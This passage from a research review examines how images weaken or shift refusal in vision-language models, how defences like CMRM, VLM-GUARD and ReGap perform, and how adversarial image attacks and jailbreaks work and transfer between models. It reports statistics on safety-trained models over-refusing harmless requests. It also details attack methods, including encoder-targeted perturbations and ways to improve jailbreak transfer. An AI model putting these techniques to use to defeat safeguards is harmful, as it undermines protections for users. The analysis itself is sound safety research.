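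However, some of the improvement may come from confusion instead of restored refusal. The judge counted refusals as safe, and a muddled reply can also pass as safe. In the paper's only worked example, per-request CMRM at full strength made LLaVA reply that it wasn't sure what the user meant. Liu and colleagues did not measure how often the corrected models refused harmless requests, or test whether a random push of the same size would have worked. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences* (2026) treats comparison with a random push as a basic control and applies it to five such directions, including CMRM's.

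*VLM-GUARD* (2025) uses directions related to harm instead of images. It finds them by comparing the language model's states for 64 harmful and 64 harmless text requests. When a new request falls on the harmful side, the method strengthens that part of the state. With LLaVA-1.5, adding a blank image raised the success rate of 100 harmful instructions from 15% to 34%, and the method reduced it to 6%. It also reduced the text-only rate from 15% to 4%, so it strengthens refusal generally instead of just undoing the image's effect.

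*VLM-GUARD* attributes the problem to a "modality gap" that makes harmful and harmless requests harder to tell apart. The research it cites for this gap is about CLIP's contrastive modality gap, not the representation gap. Its explanation also differs from the example above, where the shift leaves harmful and harmless requests as far apart as before.

### Are models with a larger gap less safe?

*Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (Yang, Stice and colleagues, 2025) compares models' unsafe rates with their MIR, the measure of distance between image and text tokens across layers. The unsafe rate on 750 harmful requests, each paired with a related photograph, correlated at 0.71 with the finished models' MIR and at 0.78 with their MIR after the first training stage. MIR before and after fine-tuning correlated at 0.93. Yang and colleagues conclude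 that the gap forms in the first stage, persists through fine-tuning and makes models less safe.

These correlations come from about five models, most of them versions of LLaVA-1.5, and the MIR values come from only 100 image-prompt pairs. The correlations with the unsafe rate are too low to pass the usual 5% significance test, which requires a correlation above 0.88 with five models or above 0.81 with six.

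The models also share parts. The two 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA have the same MIR after the first stage (2.69), and so do the two 7-billion-parameter versions (3.35), because in each pair only the fine-tuning differs. The larger models have a smaller gap, but they also have a stronger language model, which may refuse more reliably for other reasons. The smaller model's MIR then fell to 3.09 with full fine-tuning but rose to 3.81 with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights.

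### ReGap, a penalty on distance

Deliberately changing the gap is a better test than comparing existing models. Yang and colleagues did this with ReGap, which adds a penalty to the first training stage, when only the adapter learns. For an example with m image tokens v and n text embeddings t, the penalty is

L(gap) = (1/mn) Σₐ Σ_b ‖vₐ − t_b‖²,

and the total loss is L(caption) + αL(gap). They set α early in training so that the two parts have similar sizes, then keep it fixed.

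Yang and colleagues describe this as fine-grained matching, but expanding the squares gives

L(gap) = ‖μᵥ − μₜ‖² + sᵥ² + sₜ²,

where μᵥ and μₜ are the average image token and text embedding, and s² is the average squared distance of each kind of vector from its own average. The text embeddings are frozen at this stage. The penalty can therefore fall only if the image tokens move towards the average text embedding or towards each other. It would be lowest if every image token were the same vector, which would erase the picture, and only the caption loss prevents this. No part of the penalty links a patch showing a dog to the word "dog".

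For the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA with LoRA, ReGap's largest improvement was on the 750 requests with related photographs, where the unsafe rate fell from 68.3% to 52.0%. It made almost no difference on FigStep, where the harmful request appears as writing in the picture (59.0% before and 58.8% after). The model's average unsafe rate over seven tests fell from 50.4% to 44.8%. The average fell more for ShareGPT4V, from 39.5% to 30.6%.

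An independent result supports the idea that the gap matters in some tests. MoCa, the learned scaling and offset that Huang and colleagues used to lower MIR, reduced the unsafe rate by 17.5 points on the same 750 requests, but its average improvement over the seven tests was only 2.4 points.

ReGap may also work partly by weakening the image's influence on the model. The norms of LLaVA's image tokens are normally around 40 times those of text embeddings, so a penalty on distance must shrink the image tokens considerably, and it also makes them more alike. Scores fell on eight of ten ordinary image benchmarks, by as much as 2.6 points for reading text in photographs. These drops are consistent with the penalty removing some visual detail along with the gap, though they are too small to suggest that the model lost much of its ability to use images.

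The improvement also seems too small for the gap to be the main cause. ReGap cut the finished model's MIR from 3.81 to 1.85, the lowest value in the study. Yet even at its most improved, the model's unsafe rate was 52.0%, twice Vicuna's 26.1% on the same requests in text. Applying the penalty to the language model's first three layers or to its last layer left the rate at about 63%. Yang and colleagues don't report MIR for those versions, which makes it harder to tell whether safety improves as the gap narrows.

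### Fine-tuning also weakens refusal

Yang and colleagues' text-only figure comes from Vicuna before any training on images, so the difference between 26.1% and 68.3% combines the effects of adding an image and fine-tuning the language model.

Fine-tuning alone can make a language model refuse far less reliably. In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) used automatic filters to remove unsafe text and images from LLaVA's data, then trained LLaMA-2 Chat, a language model with extensive safety training, on what remained. The average share of harmful replies on two sets of harmful requests still rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. The requests contained only text, so image tokens can't have caused the increase.

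The same training made the model refuse fewer harmless requests. On XSTest, which contains safe questions with alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process, its refusal rate fell from 68.0% to 19.6%. So the training seems to have made the model more willing to answer in general. Its performance on ordinary language tasks hardly changed.

Lee and colleagues also repeated the training with layers 6 to 14 frozen, because earlier research had linked those layers to refusal. The model stayed safer on text prompts but improved only modestly on prompts with images. Freezing other layers did not help in the same way. Changes to layers 6 to 14 therefore explain part of the loss of safety on text, but something else weakens refusal when an image is present.

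Testing the same fine-tuned model with and without an image separates the effect of the image from that of fine-tuning, because the weights stay the same. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the fine-tuned LLaVA had an unsafe rate of only 1.91% on direct requests in text, so the image accounted for nearly all of the failures on those requests. Lee and colleagues used a different language model, and their text tests included many disguised requests, on which fine-tuning may do more harm.

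A frozen language model avoids the second cause, since its behaviour in text cannot change. The original MiniGPT-4, for example, has a Q-Former and a frozen Vicuna. In Yang and colleagues' tests, its unsafe rate was 55.7% on the requests with related photographs, compared with 26.1% for Vicuna in text. This suggests that images can weaken refusal without fine-tuning. The comparison is rough, though, because part of MiniGPT-4's training data was missing and the versions of Vicuna may differ.

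### Safety training on images and over-refusal

Developers can also train a model to refuse harmful requests that come with images. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, training on VLGuard, a widely used dataset for this purpose, reduced LLaVA's unsafe rate on VLSafe to between 0.23% and 2.03%, slightly better than CMRM. The drawback is over-refusal, or refusing harmless requests.

Lee and colleagues added VLGuard training after the ordinary image training and reduced harmful replies to 0.7%, both with and without images. But the refusal rate on XSTest's safe questions rose from 19.6% to 73.2%, and the average score on three image benchmarks fell from 64.3 to 42.3, mostly because of a near-total collapse on one of them. Mixing VLGuard into the ordinary training avoided both problems, but the rate of harmful replies without images was still 44.8%.

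Newer models can refuse even more harmless requests after safety training. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a result in which VLGuard training raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's refusal rate on harmless requests from 21.0% to 95.0%. Some models appear to learn superficial cues. *Safety Mirage* (2025) traces part of the problem to single words in the training questions, where "share" usually appeared with a refusal and "what" with an answer.

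The presence of an image can also become such a cue. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that one model trained on VLGuard refused 38% of safe instructions given as text alone, and nearly half of them when they came with a white image. In the original problem, a blank image had the opposite effect and made LLaVA refuse less.

### Does the effect persist in newer models?

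In the most thorough test of this, *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (September 2026), Zhang, Feng and colleagues sent 17 open models 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky. They tested five of the models with reasoning both on and off, which gave 22 settings. A blank image clearly changed the models' willingness to refuse in 17 settings, lowering it in seven and raising it in ten.

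To separate general caution from the ability to recognise harm, Zhang and colleagues used signal detection theory. Let H be the share of harmful requests a model refuses and F the share of harmless ones. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0. Then

separation = z(H) − z(F), and threshold = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

A lower threshold means that the model refuses more requests of every kind. When a version of LLaVA-1.5 without safety training on images was given a blank image, its refusal rate fell from 61.8% to 29.3% for harmful requests (H) and from 20.9% to 4.8% for harmless ones (F). Its threshold rose from 0.25 to 1.10, but its separation stayed at about 1.1, so it distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones as well as before. This contradicts the blurring of that distinction that *VLM-GUARD* describes in the same kind of model, although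 separation did fall in 8 of the 22 settings.

The table shows refusal rates in percent for five of the settings.

| Model | Harmful, text | Harmful, blank image | Harmless, text | Harmless, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 without VLGuard data | 61.8 | 29.3 | 20.9 | 4.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 with VLGuard data | 87.2 | 95.4 | 56.8 | 71.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 96.9 | 98.5 | 50.3 | 77.6 |
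| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 97.5 | 93.4 | 50.8 | 27.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning | 92.7 | 91.6 | 40.9 | 45.3 |

Adding a blank image made one version of LLaVA refuse more and the other refuse less, and the two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B also split this way. If distance from text always weakened refusal, all four would have refused less. Zhang and colleagues do not explain the direction of the change, but the LLaVA results suggest that safety training on images can reverse it. The shifts in Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B were too small to be clear, so a blank image does not necessarily change how often a model refuses.

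Ordinary photographs changed the threshold about as much as blank images did. Extra input length does not usually explain the change, because neutral text of the same length did not reproduce it in 11 of the 15 settings that allowed a comparison.

Experiments on models' internal states support part of Liu and colleagues' mechanism. When Zhang and colleagues stopped later positions in LLaVA from attending to the image tokens, the share of harmful requests it refused rose from 29.2% to 55.0%, close to the 61.1% it refused in text. They also measured the average change that a blank image makes to the last input token's state in Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. Adding that change at one layer, with no image present, raised the number of harmless requests the model refused from 44 to 65 out of 100. With a random change of the same size, it refused 39. A shift in internal states can therefore change refusal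 by itself, but the shift from a blank image made this model more likely to refuse.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*. They tested ten recent models and found that refusal depends mainly on the text of the request. With a blank image, refusal of harmful requests fell from 90.7% to 85.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 79.2% to 71.8% for GLM-4.1V, but changed by less than four points for most of the other models. Zhang and colleagues call this conclusion incorrect.

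The two sets of results can be reconciled. Li and colleagues chose 472 harmful requests that models usually refuse in text, and a moderate change in threshold rarely affects such clear cases, though it can change how a model responds to borderline ones. In Zhang and colleagues' data, adding a blank image changed Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct's refusal rate by 1.6 points on harmful requests and by 27.3 points on harmless requests that sound risky.

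Li and colleagues also searched each model for neurons whose activity made refusal more likely. Using text requests, they found between 48 and 130 per model. Holding these neurons at their usual level for safe requests reduced refusal of harmful requests by an average of 43 points across conditions with and without images, though in some models it mainly removed the standard wording of a refusal. When they repeated the search with harmful images, they found at most nine neurons, and suppressing those changed refusal by about one point.

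When images are present, refusal thus seems to rely largely on mechanisms that respond to harmful text. The pattern also appeared in models whose developers describe them as natively multimodal, so an adapter between separately trained parts is probably not its only cause.

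## Does the adapter add a weakness to adversarial images?

Even unaltered images, such as blank ones and ordinary photographs, can change how often a model refuses. When an attacker deliberately changes the pixels, experiments suggest that the encoder is the main weakness, though Q-Formers may also contribute to a lesser extent. Most of these experiments measure wrong answers to ordinary questions, not harmful replies.

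### How a small change reaches the language model

A patch in LLaVA-1.5 has 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 colour values, which the encoder first multiplies by learned weights and adds up. Suppose the weights all have the same size w but differ in sign, and each colour value changes by ε. If the values move up or down at random, most of the effects cancel, and the sum typically shifts by about √588 × εw, or 24εw. If an attacker matches the direction of each change to the sign of its weight, nothing cancels and the sum shifts by 588εw, about 24 times as far. For a feature that depends equally on all 338,688 values in the image, the attacker's shift is about 582 times the random one. This helps explain why GLM-5.3 withstood random noise well above the usual adversarial budget.

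Later layers can enlarge an attacker's change to the image. Each layer's matrix stretches some directions and shrinks others, by factors called singular values, and an attacker can search for a change that every layer stretches. A change that grows by 20% in each of the encoder's 24 layers ends up about 80 times as large. Normalisation limits the length of the features, so much of the damage is to their direction, and they come to represent something that isn't in the picture.

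An attack can also erase information. In *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026) found that attacks tend to turn internal vectors towards directions that the next layer almost deletes. When they designed an attack specifically to do this, Qwen2.5-VL's descriptions were 8 to 20% less similar to the originals than under the strongest rival attack. The difference was at most 7.5% for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.8% for Gemma 3. Qwen2.5-VL has the largest share of these directions and Gemma 3 the smallest, which fits the idea that erasure causes the extra damage, but three models are too few to establish it.

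For a linear adapter, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, derive a lower limit on how much of the change gets through. If ΔV is the change in the encoder features and W is the adapter's matrix, the change in the image tokens is ΔZ = ΔV W, and

‖ΔZ‖ ≥ σ ‖ΔV‖,

where σ is the smallest singular value of W. They measured a value of 0.597 in LLaVA-1.5, so the change keeps at least 60% of its size. The formula covers a single matrix, whereas LLaVA-1.5's adapter has two with a nonlinear function between them. But their measurements also show that larger changes in the features produce larger changes in the image tokens. An adapter that preserves all the detail in the encoder's features preserves the attacker's changes too.

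A Q-Former has no such lower limit. It can filter out a change to patches that its queries don't attend to, or magnify a small change by shifting attention to different patches. Suppose a query gives one patch a score of 5 and another 4, so the softmax assigns them weights of 73% and 27%. If an attack swaps the scores, the query draws mostly on the wrong patch. So the architecture alone doesn't determine whether a Q-Former makes an attack weaker or stronger.

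### Attacking the encoder alone

LLaVA, BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 all use one of two public encoders, CLIP's ViT-L/14 or the larger ViT-g/14 from EVA-CLIP. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Security Threat of Compressed Projectors in Large Vision-Language Models* that none of these models changes the encoder's weights during training. An attacker can therefore prepare one image and use it on any system with the same encoder, a risk that *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* describes. *PA-Attack* (2026) adds that such an image could disrupt many tasks, because they all depend on the same visual features.

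Mei and colleagues measured how much damage this kind of attack can do. They changed each image to turn CLIP's patch features as far as possible from their original directions. The attack used no question, adapter or language model. The table shows results with a budget of 4/255, half the budget used in many studies. OpenFlamingo is an open reproduction of Flamingo, so it uses a resampler with learned queries.

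| Test | LLaVA-1.5 7B, original images | LLaVA-1.5 7B, attacked | OpenFlamingo 9B, original images | OpenFlamingo 9B, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions (CIDEr) | 115.5 | 7.1 | 79.7 | 3.7 |
| Flickr30k captions (CIDEr) | 77.5 | 6.3 | 60.1 | 3.2 |
| VQAv2 questions (%) | 74.5 | 38.4 | 48.5 | 32.8 |
| TextVQA questions (%) | 37.1 | 10.1 | 23.8 | 5.7 |

LLaVA's VQAv2 score under attack is close to the 37.0% that GPT-J reached on the same dataset without images. GPT-J is an older and weaker model, so the comparison is rough, but the attack seems to have removed most of the benefit of the image.

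Extending the attack to the language model's internal vectors added little. It gave LLaVA a COCO score of 7.3 instead of 7.1 and a Flickr30k score of 5.4 instead of 6.3, and it took almost four times as long. The scores were already so low that they had little room to fall. On TextVQA, where the original attack left a higher score, an attack that used the whole model and the correct answers reduced LLaVA's score to zero.

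An attacker benefits from knowing which features the adapter uses. When Mei and colleagues attacked CLIP's summary vector, which LLaVA doesn't use, LLaVA still answered 50.0% of the VQAv2 questions correctly.

Replacing LLaVA's standard CLIP encoder with FARE, a version of CLIP trained to resist adversarial images, raised its COCO score under attack from 3.7 to 48.6 at a budget of 8/255. It also lowered the score on unaltered images from 115.5 to 102.4.

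Training the encoder together with the language model doesn't make it robust by itself. Qwen3-VL's developers did this, but *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) reports that the model's accuracy under attack fell to 28.7% on captioning and 37.9% on visual questions. Joint training may still make attacks prepared on a public encoder less effective, because it changes the encoder, and *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) finds that attacks on one encoder often fail on models with another.

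### Comparing Q-Formers with perceptrons

Zhang and colleagues tested whether adversarial images do more damage when they target the adapter than when they target the encoder. They used 2,000 questions about photographs from VQAv2 and a perturbation budget of 8/255. For each photograph, they made one image to change the encoder's output as much as possible, measured by squared error, and another to do the same to the adapter's output. They reasoned that if the second image did more damage, the adapter must add a weakness of its own.

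Four of the models were versions of InstructBLIP, which has a Q-Former, and two were versions of LLaVA-1.5, which has a two-layer perceptron. The scores are percentages.

| Model | Language model | Original images | Attack on encoder output | Attack on adapter output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | FlanT5-XL | 72.4 | 43.5 | 34.2 |
| InstructBLIP | FlanT5-XXL | 71.9 | 43.6 | 31.0 |
| InstructBLIP | Vicuna-7B | 75.5 | 44.9 | 41.5 |
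| InstructBLIP | Vicuna-13B | 68.2 | 42.0 | 37.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Vicuna-7B | 77.3 | 69.3 | 71.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Vicuna-13B | 78.6 | 70.6 | 72.9 |

Attacks on the Q-Former's output lowered InstructBLIP's scores by 3.5 to 12.6 points more than attacks on the encoder did, while attacks on the perceptron's output did slightly less damage to LLaVA than attacks on the encoder. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance, because repeating the attacks with five random seeds barely changed the scores.

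All four InstructBLIP models share the same encoder and Q-Former design, yet the extra loss was much larger with FlanT5 than with Vicuna. The difference was even greater with the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, which penalises large changes to the image rather than setting a fixed limit on them. When this attack targeted the Q-Former, the two FlanT5 models scored 15.9 and 11.5, while the Vicuna models scored 40.2 and 34.0. A model that ignored the picture should score well above 16, so the FlanT5 models must have been giving systematically wrong or unusable answers. The language model, or the way its Q-Former was fine-tuned, clearly affects the result.

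The CW comparison is also less fair than the fixed-budget one. Zhang and colleagues used the same penalty setting for attacks on the encoder and the adapter. If the Q-Former's output produces larger squared errors, that setting allows larger changes to the pixels.

### Substitute adapters and fewer image tokens

An attacker might know that a model has a Q-Former without having its weights, so Zhang and colleagues tried Q-Formers from other InstructBLIP models. Attacks using these lowered the target's score by 1.8 to 5.5 points more than attacks on the encoder did. Oddly, against the Vicuna-7B version, the Q-Former from the Vicuna-13B version worked better than the target's own, lowering the score to 39.8 rather than 41.5. Part of the advantage therefore doesn't depend on having the target's weights.

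They also trained substitute Q-Formers from scratch, using the same encoder but different language models. With these substitutes, the attacker's advantage became small, judging by the average scores for the four InstructBLIP models.

| Attack | Fixed budget (8/255) | CW |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.5 | 71.5 |
| Encoder output | 43.5 | 41.5 |
| One substitute Q-Former | 40.4 | 40.3 |
| Three substitute Q-Formers | 38.2 | 37.6 |

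One substitute lowered the average by only 3.1 points with a fixed budget and 1.2 with CW. Even here the attacker may have had an advantage, because the substitutes were trained on COCO, the source of VQAv2's photographs. Against LLaVA-1.6, attacking through a substitute perceptron never worked better than attacking the encoder directly, whether the perceptron was taken from LLaVA-1.5 or trained from scratch.

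A Q-Former could also be weak because it has so few outputs. To test this, Zhang and colleagues averaged LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens over small squares, leaving either 144 or 36, which is close to the Q-Former's 32. With 36 tokens, the score was 73.1 on the original images, 66.7 after an attack on the encoder and 67.3 after an attack on the adapter. So having few tokens isn't enough to make the adapter the better target. But averaging over fixed squares is very different from attention, because an attacker can't change which patches go into each average.

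### Is the Q-Former to blame?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the weakness is inherent in the Q-Former's architecture. They recommend perceptrons for systems that need high security, combined with averaging if developers want fewer tokens. Their results support the narrower claim that an attacker facing an InstructBLIP model gains a few points by aiming at a Q-Former instead of the encoder alone.

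Most of the damage to the InstructBLIP models didn't require targeting the Q-Former. Attacks on the encoder's output lowered their scores by 26 to 31 points, which was 69 to 90% of the drop when the attack targeted the Q-Former. The same kind of attack lowered LLaVA's score by only 8 points. *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* (Cao, Li et al., 2025) reports a similar pattern in attacks that try to make a model describe a scene the attacker chose. An encoder-only attack fully succeeded on 66 to 73% of images with three Q-Former models and on 47% with LLaVA.

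The two groups of models differ in more than the adapter. InstructBLIP uses EVA-CLIP's encoder with images of 224 by 224 pixels, while LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP's smaller encoder with images of 336 by 336. InstructBLIP's language model stayed frozen, while LLaVA-1.5's was trained on images and may have learned to tolerate imperfect features. The Q-Former could also contribute to the damage from encoder attacks, because the corrupted features still pass through it. The published scores aren't enough to separate these causes.

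LLaVA's small loss probably reflects the weakness of the attack more than the robustness of the model. Mei and colleagues compared ways of measuring the change in LLaVA's encoder features. With a budget of 4/255, maximising Euclidean distance reduced the VQAv2 score to 53.6, while minimising cosine similarity reduced it to 38.4. Zhang and colleagues used squared error, which rewards the same kind of change as Euclidean distance, and only 20 attack steps instead of 100. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), an attack with a budget of 8/255 reduced LLaVA-1.5's VQAv2 score from 75.5 to 26.3. That 49-point loss is larger than any InstructBLIP model's loss in the fixed-budget test, so the apparent robustness of LLaVA's design did not hold under a stronger attack.

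Squared error may be especially unsuitable for the perceptron's output. LLaVA's image tokens vary greatly in length, and an attack can produce a large squared error by lengthening a few of them. The language model normalises length before attention, so this may hardly affect the answer. This could explain why attacks aimed at the perceptron did less damage than attacks aimed at the encoder, even if the perceptron offers no protection.

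The large difference between adapter types doesn't appear in encoder attacks based on cosine similarity either. In Mei and colleagues' main test, LLaVA lost 94% of its COCO caption score, and OpenFlamingo, which also has a CLIP encoder but uses a resampler with learned queries, lost 95%. On VQAv2, OpenFlamingo lost a smaller share than LLaVA. The two models differ in other ways, and a resampler isn't a Q-Former, but these results don't suggest that learned queries worsen damage to the encoder's features.

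A Q-Former can also help an attacker even when the target model doesn't have one. Cao and colleagues used a Q-Former that had completed only the first stage of BLIP-2's training to create images meant to produce a chosen wrong answer. Their attack succeeded 83% of the time on BLIP-2 and 66% on LLaVA, compared with 64% and 46% for a standard attack using only the encoder. LLaVA has no Q-Former, so a weakness in its own adapter can't explain the gain there. The Q-Former probably helps because it learned from captions which visual features matter for language, which helps the attacker choose what to change. The gains over the strongest competing method were only 1 point on BLIP-2 and 5 on LLaVA.

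The substitute's training matters as well as its architecture. When Zhang and colleagues trained a substitute Q-Former only to generate captions, attacks using it left an average score of 40.7, compared with 43.5 for attacks on the encoder alone. When they trained the same architecture only to judge whether images and captions matched, the score was 48.2, so the attack was weaker than attacking the encoder alone.

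The same team's earlier paper, *QAVA* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025), shows that the Q-Former's output is at least a convenient target. InstructBLIP's Q-Former processes the question as well as the image, so not knowing the question might weaken an attack. The team prepared images using 25 random questions unrelated to the picture. An attack on the whole model lowered the Vicuna-7B version's score from 78.0 to 54.5, while an attack on the Q-Former's output lowered it to 44.1, close to the 42.4 that a whole-model attack achieved with the real questions. But *QAVA* doesn't include an attack on the encoder, which needs no question. In the later comparison, such an attack lowered the same model's score to 44.9, although on a different set of questions.

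None of these experiments measured the representation gap, so they are only indirect evidence about whether it makes models vulnerable. LLaVA-1.5's image tokens have much larger norms than its text embeddings, yet an attacker gained nothing by targeting those tokens instead of the encoder's features. This result gives little support to the idea that the adapter's poor match with text adds a weakness, at least for attacks that cause wrong answers.

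### What would a matched experiment look like?

A fair comparison would change only the adapter. Every version would use the same encoder weights, image size and language model, with the language model either frozen in all versions or trained in all of them. The adapters should include a Q-Former, a resampler, a perceptron and a perceptron with averaged outputs, all trained on the same data, with several training runs of each. The Q-Former would need its usual first stage of training, so the other adapters should get a comparable amount of extra training.

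The attacks also need to be comparable. Each version should face attacks on the encoder, the adapter and the whole model, using both squared error and cosine similarity, with the same number of steps and the same limit on the size of the changes. The best measure of a system's vulnerability is its score under the strongest of these attacks, because a real attacker can choose which one to use. Random changes of the same size would show how much of the damage depends on choosing the changes deliberately, and a blind control, run without the image, would show when a model has lost all benefit from it.

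Much of this is already feasible. Cha and colleagues varied only the adapter in their accuracy tests, and researchers could attack models built the same way. As a precedent, *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models* (2024) examines how choices such as the encoder, image resolution and training data affect a model's resistance to attack.

No 2026 study appears to have repeated Zhang and colleagues' comparison using matched models. The evidence on accuracy also remains unsettled. *LLaVA-UHD v4* (2026) argues for a direct comparison between resamplers and perceptrons.

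## Why do some adversarial images work on other models while others fail?

An attacker who knows which encoder a model uses can attack the encoder alone, but companies seldom publish that detail for commercial models. Otherwise, the attacker can make the adversarial image with a different model, called the surrogate, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. This often succeeds against image classifiers, because classifiers with different designs tend to make the same mistake on the same altered picture. Text jailbreaks, which are text inputs that defeat a model's refusals, also often transfer between chat models. Researchers therefore had good reason to expect image jailbreaks to transfer between vision-language models, but a large 2024 study found that they rarely did.

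### Image jailbreaks that fail on other models

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested image jailbreaks on more than 40 open models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. Most of the models came from Prismatic, a set that pairs various vision encoders (CLIP, SigLIP, or SigLIP with DINOv2) with various language models. In each attack, the researchers adjusted one image until it made a model likely to comply with many different harmful requests, then tried that image on the other models. Claude 3 Opus rated how harmful and useful the replies were.

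Each of the 30 models was vulnerable to an image optimised against it, whether or not its language model had received safety training. But these images had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same encoder or the same language model. An image optimised against eight models at once worked on all eight but still failed on every model outside the group.

The images transferred only between near-copies of the same model. Four models started from the same encoder, language model and random adapter weights, and three of them were trained on additional data. An image optimised against the model without the extra data raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40 and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model itself. Further training of a single model also weakened the attack. An image made after one pass through the training data scored 87.5% on that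 version, but only about 40% on the version after three passes, which scored about 30% without an attack. When Schaeffer and colleagues optimised an image against eight near-copies of a target, it worked almost as well on the target as a direct attack.

One near-copy resisted even that. It had the same starting weights as the others, but its adapter had trained alone for a first stage, while the others went straight to joint training. Training changed only the adapter and the language model, so all the models received identical encoder features from the altered image, and the encoder can't explain the resistance. This fits the earlier evidence from random projectors that two models built from the same parts can learn different codes for images during joint training.

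### Changes to the input and changes to internal vectors

An explanation first proposed in 2025 distinguishes attacks on the input, which all models share, from attacks on a model's internal vectors. According to *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, attacks on the input transfer easily between models, but attacks on internal vectors transfer only if the models' internal geometries match.

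Two models can compute the same function with different internal vectors. Suppose one model converts a picture into the two-dimensional vector (3, 1) and outputs its dot product with (1, 0), which is 3. A second model's internal space is rotated by 90°, so it converts the same picture into (−1, 3) and outputs the dot product with (0, 1), which is also 3.

An attacker who adds (2, 0) directly to the internal vector changes the first model's vector to (5, 1) and its output to 5. The same addition changes the second model's vector to (1, 3), but its output stays at 3. If the attacker instead alters the picture so that the first model's encoder produces (5, 1), the second model's encoder converts the altered picture into its own coordinates, which gives (−1, 5), and its output also rises to 5.

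The same calculation works in any number of dimensions. Let h be the first model's internal vector and w the vector that produces its output, w·h. The second model uses Qh and Qw, where Q is a rotation, so its output is (Qw)·(Qh) = w·h. The first model is most sensitive to changes along w. A step of length ε in that direction raises its output by ε‖w‖, while the same step changes the second model's output by

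ε (Qw)·w / ‖w‖ = ε‖w‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w and Qw. For a random rotation in D dimensions, cos θ averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√D. In the 4,096 dimensions of Vicuna-7B's vectors, that is 1/64. The step would typically have about 1/64 of its original effect, and half the time it would push the output the wrong way. Fewer than one rotation in 100 million would give a cosine as far from zero as 0.1.

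The proof in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* covers linear models that compute identical functions. Real models differ by more than a rotation, but they also share some structure, including part of how they arrange words. The theory therefore explains how transfer can fail but doesn't predict how often it will.

### Tests on three kinds of model

The researchers tested the idea on classifiers, language models and vision-language models. Pixel changes that fooled one image classifier also fooled others. Changes to a classifier's internal vectors fooled that classifier just as well but failed on others, even those with the same architecture.

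For language models, the researchers placed a set of optimised vectors in front of the text embeddings. Because these vectors didn't have to correspond to any words, they depended on the model's own coordinates. They could defeat refusals in the model they were optimised on, but almost never in an independently developed one. They did transfer between fine-tuned versions of a single Llama model. At the layer the researchers compared, these versions' representations of the same text had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independent models.

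Text jailbreaks transferred between vision-language models, but image jailbreaks did not. When the researchers bypassed the encoder and adapter by optimising the adapter's output vectors directly, those vectors did transfer. This suggests that image jailbreaks fail to transfer because each model's adapter converts the same picture into different vectors. This mismatch between the image tokens of different models is separate from the representation gap between image tokens and text, because an adapter could produce tokens that closely resemble text but still differ from every other adapter's.

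There is also causal evidence that similar representations help attacks transfer, although it comes from text. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* studied 33 jailbreaks across 20 open models and found that they transferred more often between models with similar internal vectors for harmless prompts. Training models to imitate other models on harmless text alone made them more similar and increased transfer. Jailbreaks that asked the model to play a character also transferred far more often than ones written in a cipher, probably because all the models had learned to understand ordinary language in similar ways.

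### Aren't pixels a shared input?

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* argues that image jailbreaks behave like attacks on internal vectors because images pass through an adapter specific to each model, whereas text reaches each model through a shared tokenizer. The same altered image therefore arrives in different language models as almost unrelated vectors. This is the paper's answer to the objection that, under the theory, image jailbreaks should count as input-space attacks and transfer, since they change pixels that every model can receive.

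Different coordinates alone can't stop a pixel change from transferring. In the toy case, each model has its own encoder with its own coordinates, and the altered picture still works on both. Text isn't fully shared between models either, since model families use different tokenizers and every language model has its own table of embeddings. For transfer to fail, the two models must also respond differently to the altered picture once each has encoded it.

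An image pattern that makes one model abandon a refusal probably exploits an accident of that model's training, and training does little to make other models respond the same way. Models learn to give similar descriptions of a photograph of a dog, even if they represent it differently internally, but ordinary training images don't teach them to abandon a refusal when they see a particular pattern.

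A related reason, Schaeffer and colleagues suggest, is that an image gives the attacker too much freedom. A 512 by 512 pixel image can take about 10^1,900,000 forms, while a 20-token text jailbreak can take about 10^100. If a vast number of images defeat one model's refusals, the optimisation is unlikely to find one that also works on other models. This would also explain why attacking eight models together took about as many steps as attacking one.

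A newer result supports this explanation. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) made image jailbreaks transfer better, partly by restricting the images the optimisation could produce. They made one image with Qwen2-VL-7B and tested it on five other open models. On AdvBench, a set of direct harmful requests, the average success rate rose from 6.0% to 52.2%.

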